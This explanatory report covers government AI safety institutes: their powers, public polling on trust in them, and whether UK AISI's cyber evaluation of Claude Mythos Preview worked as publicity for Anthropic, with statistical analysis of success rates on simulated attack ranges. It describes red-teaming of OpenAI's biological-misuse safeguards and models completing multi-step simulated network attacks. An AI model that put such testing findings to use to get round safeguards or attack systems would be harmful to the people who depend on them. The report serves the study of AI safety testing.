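# Public trust in government AI safety institutes and the charge that they promote particular developers

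## What are government AI safety institutes, and what would it mean for one to promote a developer?

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to approve or block a model. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, a smaller American centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. Both concentrate on frontier models, the most capable at any given time, and both need the cooperation of developers, the companies that build those models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Developers give access voluntarily and can withdraw it.

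This arrangement invites the suspicion that an institute might end up serving the handful of companies it depends on for material, by vouching for their products or making them look more impressive than their rivals'. Judging whether this happens requires evidence and a definition of "promote", and both are hard to discuss without knowing what the institutes do.

### The two institutes

According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI's abilities were accelerating. The government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce with an initial £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The Department for Science,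 Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the government's reasons. Most testing of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, to no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also required secret national security knowledge that only governments hold.

The AI Security Institute is part of that department. It had two dozen researchers in February 2024 and now reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding per financial year. The New York Times gave a larger figure of £360 million, and a Bloomberg columnist writing in Mint in September 2026 gave £240 million for 2025 alongside the £66 million. The larger figures are hard to reconcile with the annual budget unless they cover several years. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) included an additional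 £120 million for testing and technical standards.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security". Ten days later he wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's existing focus on risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud (Kyle, 2025). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, included his assurance that the work would not change, but it also ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. A year earlier the institute had published a case study of chatbots giving different career advice to teenagers from richer and poorer families, so the change at least narrowed the institute's scope.

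NIST formally established the American centre in February 2024 as the US AI Safety Institute, following an executive order of October 2023. The institute soon signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, as TechRepublic reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary under President Trump, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* said the centre would stay within NIST, which is part of the department, and serve as industry's main point of contact in government for testing.

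On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The centre then took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, officially CAISSI. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), expected the order to change very little in the short run. The tasks listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are nearly word for word those in Lutnick's statement, with "SI" in place of "AI".

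CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). By November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. But in May 2026, NIST reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, and announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

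Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore have set up similar bodies. The OECD's entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes them as modelled on the British one. These institutes cooperate through an international network that met in Seoul in July 2026.

### One test from start to finish

In May 2025 UK AISI began trying to break the safeguards that OpenAI had built against biological misuse of its models. The fullest public record of this work is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The collaboration ran for several months, unlike a quick check just before a launch, but the order of events is much the same in both.

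The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes how staff prepare for an evaluation before they have the model. They design and approve their experiments and draft the form of the final report, because a developer may allow little time before release. They also give each company and each exercise a code name and limit who knows about it.

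Developers give the institutes access for testing. OpenAI, for example, gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy documents and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. Testers ask for models with fewer guardrails so they can measure capability and refusal separately, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to answer it.

Testing came next. UK AISI's staff described three tiers in 2024, and called them a work in progress:

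- automated tests, which take a few days to run and one to two weeks with checking and reporting;
- a standard tier with manual work, which takes one to two weeks and follows if the automated results suggest a relevant jump in capability;
- an elevated tier, with full red-teaming by experts (people who attack the system as an adversary would) and sometimes trials of how much the model helps a human, which can take several weeks.

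In the OpenAI case, the testers looked for general-purpose ways around the safeguards and reported their findings to the company as they worked. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, changed its products and monitoring in response, and let the institute try again. This continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

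The last step is publication, and the developer provided most of the public account. OpenAI published its account in September and referred readers to its system cards, the documents a developer issues with a model to describe its tests and risks. UK AISI's own post, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, is a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' websites for details. The institute has published results for other models under its own name. It released a first set of results from tests of leading models in May 2024, and joint British and American evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 late that year.

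Much of what the institutes find is never published. When a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had all given the institute early access to their latest models, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the government gives no "running commentary" on models tested or access granted, citing commercial and security sensitivities. In April 2026 Narayan said that over 30 models had been tested but did not list them. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations also includes models that only the developers and the government have seen. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what share of their findings the institutes publish, which will matter for any claim that they publish selectively.

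### What an institute cannot do

UK AISI set out its role in "Our approach to evaluations", a statement it published on its website in February 2024. It said that it "is not a regulator but provides a secondary check" (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It did not aim to designate any system as safe, and it took no responsibility for developers' decisions to release systems. It said it would keep the details of its methods confidential and publish "a select portion" of its results.

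Nearly three years later, this is still largely true. UK AISI has early access under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, as Paul Sandle reported in August 2026, but it has no legal means of demanding more. In September, ITPro, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. The institute also cannot stop a release. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a House of Lords debate in June 2026 in which a peer said that the institute had found ways around the guardrails of two other Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, before launch, and that Anthropic had released them regardless. The peer wanted Parliament to give the institute power to delay or prevent launches. The minister confirmed that the tests had taken place and said the government had advised companies on their defences, but she did not take up the proposal.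 eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that in August Narayan defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation. At the end of November, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking companies to work with the institute.

Other parts of the 2024 statement are also out of date. The institute now shares some of its tools openly, including Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests. It is also moving towards setting standards, as Burnham's announcement committed it to publishing details of proposed international standards. That is a larger role than a secondary check, although proposed standards are not binding.

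CAISI has no licensing power either. The US government cut off access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a time in June 2026, but it used export controls, which CAISI does not administer.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Public trust in an institute is different from its trustworthiness, which is whether it deserves that trust. People may rely on an institute that slants its findings, or dismiss a careful one because they dislike the government it belongs to.

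The distinction is easy to lose because governments often speak of trust as something to produce. In a factsheet on UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, the UK government said it was publishing the report partly to "build trust". Publication may well do that, and a poll could measure the effect, but a poll couldn't show whether the findings were right or whether the institute had left out awkward ones. Judging that requires checking whether the methods are sound, whether similar models get similar treatment, and whether outsiders can check the work. Openness to questioning also matters, and UK AISI's record on this has a small flaw. In September 2026 the House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to UK AISI's director that a meeting it had requested almost two months earlier had been confirmed only that week.

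Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that closer ties to the White House could lead CAISI to alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry. Their concern is a reason to look closely at whatever CAISI publishes, but an incentive to shade results doesn't show that CAISI has done so, and the article does not identify any finding that was altered.

### Four things "promotion" could mean

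In the broad sense, an institute promotes a developer whenever its work improves the developer's standing or sales, even if unintentionally. People who make this charge can mean quite different things by it, and evidence for one kind of promotion is often not evidence for another.

The plainest way for an institute to promote a developer is to endorse its model as safe. A published statement that the model was safe or fit for release would be evidence of this. So would a pattern of publishing reassuring results and withholding alarming ones, but establishing that pattern would require seeing the unpublished tests. UK AISI says it does not endorse models as safe, and The New York Times reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. The closest thing to an endorsement in the OpenAI case is the company's report that UK AISI considered the safeguards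 substantially stronger by the end. That is a favourable judgement about an improvement, which is weaker than a judgement that the model is safe, and it was published in OpenAI's own post.

An institute might also advertise a model's power by calling the model dangerous, because customers pay for some of the same abilities. A model that can break into a network can probably also help to defend one, and customers value skill at long technical tasks of any kind. *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's list of publications, describes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one of the strongest models the institute had tested on its cyber tasks. It was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. A security official may read that accurate description as a warning, while a buyer may read it as a recommendation. Evidence of this kind of promotion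 would include the developer or the press using the result as praise, and then a gain in demand or reputation that the rest of the launch publicity does not explain. Showing that the institute was at fault would require more, such as wording that went beyond the measurements.

Ranking one developer above its rivals is different because it requires a comparison. UK AISI makes comparisons regularly. In July 2026, it and CAISI reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American closed models on cyber capability. Such a ranking helps the developer placed first, but there is little to object to if it is correct. The charge of favouritism would have substance if the favoured models had more computing time or more expert help, or if other laboratories repeated the tests on equal terms and got a different order. UK AISI's staff asked in 2024 how much effort to spend on getting the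 best performance out of each model, and how this affects comparisons. Developers that cooperate can gain an advantage by telling the testers how to get the most from their models. Outsiders can do at least part of this check themselves, because anyone can download and run open-weight models.

An institute could favour its own country's industry while treating every domestic developer alike. CAISI's published remit gives it an incentive to do so, because it includes representing American interests against foreign regulation. Showing that an institute had acted on such an incentive would take further evidence, such as a test it applied only to foreign models, or harsher language for the same failing when the developer was foreign. Conflicting results from an institute in a third country would also count as evidence, if the methods were comparable.

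In a weaker form of promotion, a company gains simply from being tested, whatever the testers find. OpenAI listed increased adoption of AI among the results of its work with the two institutes, and wrote that outside analysis "builds accountability and trust in our systems". The British government hoped for something similar from the start. In its founding paper for the institute, it predicted that safer AI would "pave the way for increased adoption", and in its press release on the change of name, it spoke of boosting public confidence in AI to drive its uptake. So some promotion of the industry as a whole was part of the plan, and this doesn't require anyone to distort a finding.

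Some developers may benefit more than others, however. UK AISI said in 2024 that it could not test every model and chose those it thought most likely to have harmful capabilities, using the computing power spent on training as one guide. Being chosen for testing therefore suggests that a company is at the frontier. An experiment could measure how much this helps a developer by showing two groups of people the same description of the company, mentioning government testing to only one group, and comparing how much each group trusts the company and how willing each is to use its products.

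## What do the public and specialists think of these institutes?

Most people in Britain appear to have no opinion of UK AISI. In the survey behind Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, one of the few polls to include the institute by name, 54% of respondents were unsure what they thought of it. That was the highest share for any institution on the list. Another 27% viewed it unfavourably and 19% favourably.

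Any figure for public trust in the institute is based on a minority of respondents. Most of the polling cited in this debate is even less direct, because it concerns governments, companies or regulation in general.

### Polls that name an institute

Diffusion is a research group that advises politicians and campaigners on how to talk about AI, and its report recommends an independent AI regulator. For the survey, Diffusion used the polling company YouGov, which questioned an online panel of 2,911 UK adults between 27 November and 19 December 2025. Respondents rated a range of institutions and public figures as favourable or unfavourable. These are the results for five of the institutions:

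| Institution | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unsure | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent regulators | 50% | 24% | 26% | +26 |
| UK AISI | 19% | 27% | 54% | −8 |
| Local government | 33% | 54% | 14% | −21 |
| AI technology companies | 30% | 54% | 16% | −24 |
| US AI technology companies | 25% | 58% | 18% | −33 |

Among respondents who expressed a view, about 41% were favourable to UK AISI, 36% to AI companies and 68% to independent regulators. UK AISI's net score is noticeably better than that of the companies it tests, but much of that lead comes from people who have no view of the institute, since a large unsure group brings any net score closer to zero.

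Diffusion concludes from the favourability gap between regulators and the institute that the public wants an independent body with legal powers, and does not want UK AISI in its present form. That may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. "Independent regulators" describes a general category and includes a quality people like, whereas most respondents had probably never heard of the "AI Security Institute", whose name begins with a technology that 69% of the same sample said they were concerned about. Some of the unfavourable answers may be reactions to "AI" in the name. Favourability is also an imprecise measure of trust, because a person can dislike an organisation and still believe its test results.

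Diffusion sorted respondents into six groups by their attitudes to AI. Only two groups had a net favourable view of the institute, and they were also the only two with a net favourable view of AI companies, which suggests that some people see UK AISI as part of the AI world and not as a check on it. But the group Diffusion calls Pragmatic Sceptics, who use AI heavily and worry about it, rated AI companies at −49 and the institute at −2, so they apparently distinguish between the two. Diffusion used trust and concern to define the groups, so some difference between them was bound to appear. All of these answers predate the institute's press attention in 2026, and awareness may have grown since.

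Other polls asked whether the institute should have more power, and the answers were much more favourable. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reported that 74% of 2,344 UK adults supported making UK AISI a regulator, and that 82% supported mandatory testing of advanced models by the institute. ControlAI campaigns for such measures, and its summary does not give the exact questions. If half the public has no view of UK AISI, most of that 82% must have been endorsing testing itself, whoever does it. Testing was popular before the institute existed. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, a nine-country poll that the British government commissioned ahead of its 2023 summit, described support for safety testing as widespread.

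Diffusion's survey is also easy to misread. On its web page for the report, Diffusion says that 78% of the public want "the AI Security Institute, or similar" to have real powers, but the question did not mention the institute. It asked respondents to choose between trusting AI companies to manage safety voluntarily and giving the government powers to investigate, audit and halt risky systems. In another part of the survey, respondents heard an audio message arguing that UK AISI should have statutory independence and the power to switch off unsafe systems, but they heard no case against the proposal. As they listened, they moved a dial between 0 and 100, starting from 50, and the average finished at 72.2.

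The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans on AI policy, asked 1,228 people in January 2025 about what was then the US AI Safety Institute. Its *AIPI Toplines* (2025) shows that 56% supported establishing the institute in law, 12% opposed this and 32% were unsure. Respondents had first read a paragraph on the institute's mission, which included "protecting individual rights" among other worthy aims. When the next question described a bill that would also fund testing facilities and prize competitions, support fell to 47%. This nine-point drop after a change of description suggests that people did not hold these opinions firmly.

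The only figure here for public awareness comes from Australia, whose government had recently announced an AI safety institute. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 2,010 adults, in which 9% had heard of the announcements about the institute or the country's National AI Plan. One question covered both, so awareness of the institute alone may be lower. The pollsters then told all respondents in one sentence that the institute was meant to help "keep people safe from AI", and asked whether this approach would work. Most respondents were relying on that description when they answered, and 57% expected the approach to be effective, though only 12% expected it to be very effective.

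### Government, companies and independent experts

People who know nothing about an institute are likely to judge it by what they think of the government that runs it and the companies it deals with. Many people in Britain distrust the relationship between the two. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches AI and society, polled 1,928 UK adults in September 2025 and published the results that December. TechRound reported that 89% wanted an independent regulator and 84% feared that the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest when regulating AI.

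The 84% figure comes closest to the charge against UK AISI, which depends on cooperation with those companies. But the respondents were judging how ministers make rules, and UK AISI makes none. Someone could hold this fear and still think that government scientists test models honestly. The Ada Lovelace Institute also has its own position. In *Great (public) expectations*, Parker (2025), a member of its staff, used the research to argue for binding rules. But demand for independence also appears in a spring 2024 survey described in Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026). More than four in five British respondents favoured an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, as did around 60% in Italy and South Korea.

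Two other British surveys often appear in arguments about trust in AI, but neither has much bearing on trust in the institute. Ipsos questioned 3,727 UK adults between 30 May and 4 June 2025 (Oxford Internet Institute, *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*). It found that 39% saw AI as a risk to the economy, 20% saw it as an opportunity, and 38% named lack of trust as a barrier to adoption (Tony Blair Institute, *What the UK Thinks About AI*). Trust in AI differs from trust in the people who test it, and one could even rise as the other fell if an institute kept finding faults. The innovation charity Nesta asked more than 2,000 adults about AI in public services, and 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly (Horton, 2025, *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*). That question is about hospitals and councils as users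 of AI, and a person might doubt a council's chatbot without doubting a government laboratory.

Surveys in Britain and the United States found that most people have little confidence in their government to oversee AI. In Diffusion's survey, 80% distrusted the British government's ability to control AI, and 48% did not trust it at all. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 67% of them had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

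Yet Americans prefer government to companies when they have to choose between them. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters recruited from opt-in web panels. They preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. These results are compatible with Pew's, because Pew asked how well people expected the government to do, while the AI Policy Institute asked which arrangement they preferred. People can reasonably expect little of the government and still not want companies to supervise themselves. The preference weakens when respondents don't have to choose. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) found that 51% of registered voters would give the federal government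 a great deal of responsibility for AI, and 54% would give the technology industry a great deal.

The June poll also included a question that came close to describing CAISI. The AI Policy Institute told respondents that the federal government had been working with major AI companies so that its experts could test advanced models before release, with a focus on national security. 59% supported this testing and 23% opposed it, the lowest support among eight ways of asking about federal oversight. Mandatory safety testing before release had 71% support. The questions differed in other ways too, so the word "mandatory" may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is consistent with the general preference for mandatory measures.

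Fathom (2025), drawing on more than 2,000 interviews, reported that Americans trust independent experts far more than government or industry to oversee AI. Gallup found that 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests, and 54% thought the government should make the rules. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reported that, of 1,690 people surveyed in June 2026, 89% supported independent review of AI systems before deployment and 80% supported federal power to block a risky one.

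It is unclear where a safety institute belongs in this ranking. UK AISI is a body of technical experts, but it sits inside a government department. Respondents who think of its staff as independent experts would start with the goodwill shown in the Gallup figure, while those who think of them as civil servants would start with the distrust shown in Diffusion's. None of these polls measured which view people held. Diffusion's favourability scores lean towards the civil servant view, but they are weak evidence because so many respondents were unsure.

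Americans' trust in federal bodies also moves with politics. A study by AP-NORC (2026) and the data organisation USAFacts found that the share of adults with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about inflation fell from 26% to 18% between 2024 and 2026. For health care, it fell from 26% to 16%. Shifts along party lines drove both changes. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats have similarly become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. In an autumn poll covered by the Los Angeles Times in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. If people trust even inflation figures less after a change of president, they are unlikely to judge CAISI on its methods alone.

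### Specialists and journalists

Nobody appears to have polled specialists about UK AISI as Diffusion polled the public, so its reputation among them has to be inferred from what they do and write. The favourable evidence comes mostly from their actions. Other governments copied the institute, and a peer relied on its findings when asking Parliament to give it more power. OpenAI changed its safeguards in response to the institute's reports, which is better evidence of respect than the company's published praise, because OpenAI benefits from having a tester that people trust. The New York Times portrayed the institute as a laboratory hunting for dangers.

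The criticism is mainly about independence. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, welcomed signs that it might examine security weaknesses in AI models. But the group's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* also warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would declare systems safe too early, and called for evaluation insulated from industry partnerships. The warning was about what might happen, and the institute does not seem to have declared leading models safe, since it has found safety gaps in them. The concern about partnerships is harder to answer with test results, because it would apply however good the tests were.

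In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objected to a White House plan for reviewing models, arguing that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight and that a group designed with the companies it reviews is not independent. Hatheway added that CAISI already existed to evaluate models and relied on voluntary agreements, and that industry sources had described it to The New York Times as "sidelined".

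Specialists have good reasons to rate UK AISI more highly than the public does. They can read its technical reports and run its testing software, so they have more than its name to judge it by. They also tend to ask whether the tests are competent, while the Ada Lovelace polling suggests that the public worries about whose interests the government will serve. An institute could satisfy the first concern without satisfying the second. But specialists are not neutral. Many of those who know the institute best work for developers, governments or groups that want tighter regulation, all of which have a reason to want it to be credible. A civil servant in one of Diffusion's focus groups complained that current and former staff of the leading AI companies heavily populate the bodies that advise on AI policy. This is one person's account and was not specifically about UK AISI, but such close ties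 could lead insiders to think well of an institute that everyone else distrusts.

More publicity would not necessarily close the gap. The Australian respondents responded favourably to a one-sentence description of their institute, but it didn't mention whether the institute could compel companies to cooperate. People might think less of UK AISI if they learned that it tests models with developers' permission and cannot stop a release. Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% of 3,513 UK residents surveyed said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, but UK AISI can neither make nor enforce laws.

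## Did the UK institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview serve as publicity for Anthropic?

Anthropic used UK AISI's test of its Claude Mythos Preview model as publicity. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists outside evidence for the model's abilities, with the institute's result first. That makes the test promotion in the broad sense, but it is harder to establish how much Anthropic gained and whether UK AISI made the model sound more powerful than its measurements showed.

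### From the announcement to the test

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described "a striking leap" in benchmark scores, and the company was particularly worried about the model's skill at hacking. It said that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of partner companies access to the model so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, and set aside up to $100 million in usage credits.

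Many commentators took Anthropic's claims about Mythos for marketing. The AI critic Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, bet that the model was probably not as bad as Anthropic said, though he gave the company some credit for holding it back. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier called the whole thing a marketing stunt. Planet Earth and Beyond's *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who dismissed it as "BS from self-delusion". Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* cites a calculation by Tom's Hardware that Anthropic had extrapolated its figure of thousands of flaws from fewer than 200 manually checked reports.

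The writer Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, made a more detailed case. He pointed out that Anthropic had said almost the same thing about its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, though it cited 500 flaws rather than thousands. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a well-known security benchmark, up from 66.6% for Opus 4.6, which Newport considered solid but incremental progress. He also cited an experiment in which eight small, cheap models all found a flaw that Anthropic had showcased. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, according to a commenter on the post, the experimenters had given the small models the faulty code, often with hints, whereas Mythos Preview had to search for it.

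On 13 April, six days after the announcement, UK AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which describes two kinds of task. The simpler kind was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained security puzzles with a hidden piece of data to retrieve. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025.

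The harder tests used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company's network, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16. Mythos Preview failed on the other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

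Neither range had active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. Staff had also told it to attack and given it access to the network. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

### What ten attempts can show

A model that completes 3 attempts out of 10 may have a true success rate, meaning the share it would complete over a very long series, well above or below 30%. The Wilson interval is a standard way of working out the plausible range. For *k* successes in *n* attempts, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the interval are:

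(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10 this comes to 0.356 ± 0.248, so Mythos Preview might complete the simulated attack anywhere from roughly 11% to 60% of the time. UK AISI gave no such interval for the completions.

Claude Opus 4.6 also had ten attempts at the full budget and completed none of them. Its interval runs from 0% to 28%, which overlaps with the interval for Mythos Preview. If the two models were equally good and three of their twenty attempts succeeded, all three successes would belong to Mythos Preview about one time in ten by chance. The description "first model to solve it" is therefore accurate, but on its own it is fairly weak evidence that Mythos Preview is the better attacker. The gap in average steps is more informative because it includes partial progress on every attempt.

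Whether a 30% success rate is high depends on the situation. An attacker who could make five independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once about 83% of the time, or about 44% of the time at the bottom of the interval. But on a monitored network, one failed attempt might expose the attacker.

UK AISI's wording was mostly as cautious as these numbers require. The exception is its opening summary, where the institute announced "significant improvement on multi-step cyber-attack simulations", although it reported improvement on only one simulation, The Last Ones.

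### Can the test rank Mythos Preview against GPT-5.5?

On 30 April UK AISI published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that day that the institute had found it comparable to Mythos Preview, and that unlike Mythos Preview it was already on general release. Figures for the two models appeared in four places that spring, and they do not quite agree:

| Where the figures appeared | Mythos Preview, expert tasks | GPT-5.5, expert tasks | Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, The Last Ones |
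|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, 13 April | 73% | – | 3 of 10 | – |
| OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 | – | 66.7% | – | 1 of 10 |
| UK AISI, 30 April | 68.6% | 71.4% | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| UK AISI, May | – | – | 6 of 10 (newer version) | 3 of 10 |

The 30 April figures, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, put GPT-5.5 ahead by 2.8 percentage points on expert tasks. The percentages are consistent with five attempts at each of 21 tasks. If so, the gap is three attempts out of 105. OpenAI's system card gave a margin of error of about 16 points either way for GPT-5.5's score. Each model's score also changed by more than four points between publications, perhaps because the institute ran more tests or received a different version of the model. GPT-5.5 ranked second on this measure in OpenAI's card and first in the institute's later figures.

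The results for The Last Ones do not show a clear difference between the models either. Two completions in ten attempts give a confidence interval of about 6% to 51%, which mostly overlaps the interval for three completions. Both models averaged around 22 steps. So in April there was no statistical basis for ranking one above the other. The Decoder reported that the difference on expert tasks was within the margin of error.

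The results changed in May, when UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones three times. That difference is still not decisive, since two equally good models would produce a gap at least that wide more than a third of the time. GPT-5.5 had also failed Cooling Tower, which adds to the case for Mythos Preview. The institute's puzzles could no longer do much to separate the two models, because both were solving nearly all of the longest ones.

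Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is the broadest comparison. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). It concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at turning known flaws into working attacks. The index is not fully independent of UK AISI or Anthropic, because UK AISI's ranges were one of the four tests that contributed most to Mythos Preview's lead, and Anthropic had built another and supported the development of the other two.

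Epoch AI also explained why many people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal. Some early comparisons used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version on 7 April. UK AISI's first post describes testing before release, and its staff got the newer version only afterwards. The institute's April result therefore probably understated the capabilities of the product Anthropic had just announced, which makes it less plausible that the result served as an advertisement.

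### The case that the test was publicity

Anthropic's customers pay for the same skill that makes Mythos Preview dangerous, so a finding that the model is dangerous can also advertise it. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* notes that many critics of the AI industry consider its talk of danger self-serving because it makes the companies seem more valuable and powerful. Newport quotes a commentator who compared Anthropic's launches to iPhone launches, except that "the product is existential dread".

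A government laboratory's confirmation helps a company that warns of its own model's power more than another post by the company would, because the company has an obvious interest in being believed and the laboratory seems to have none. UK AISI published its results while the announcement was still in the news and journalists were looking for someone who could tell them whether it was true, which hardly anyone else could do. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that withholding the model served Anthropic's "safety first" image while making it harder for experts to validate the company's claims. UK AISI could run its test because Anthropic had given it access, and an outsider who doubted the result could not repeat it.

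The result may also have lent credibility to a claim that the institute had not tested. Anthropic's most striking claim was about finding unknown flaws in real software, but UK AISI used puzzles and simulated networks with flaws built in. Epoch AI treats these abilities separately, and its evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but Project Glasswing had also paid for much extra searching. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Newspaper readers told that a government institute had confirmed the model's hacking skills would be unlikely to notice the difference between finding unknown flaws in real software and succeeding in the institute's tests.

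Developers can drop qualifications when they retell a result, as Anthropic did in its update of 22 May. It wrote that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both of the institute's ranges from start to finish, but left out that the model had failed in 4 of 10 attempts on one range and 7 of 10 on the other, and that neither range had defenders. OpenAI was more careful with its own result, and mentioned the margin of error, the failure on the industrial range and the missing defences. However, OpenAI was writing a technical document for specialists, while Anthropic was writing a progress report for a general audience.

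Some critics suspect a financial motive for the restricted release. *Against Credulous AI Hype* suggests that Anthropic may have published its claims without the model to build excitement before selling shares to the public. The post replies to a commentator who thought Anthropic was giving up a huge amount of revenue by holding the model back. Marcus passed on a friend's view that nobody can separate real concern from fear-mongering as a marketing strategy. That may be true of motives, but a test of the model doesn't depend on them, and Anthropic could have wanted the publicity and also been right about the model.

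### Critics of Anthropic and critics of the institute

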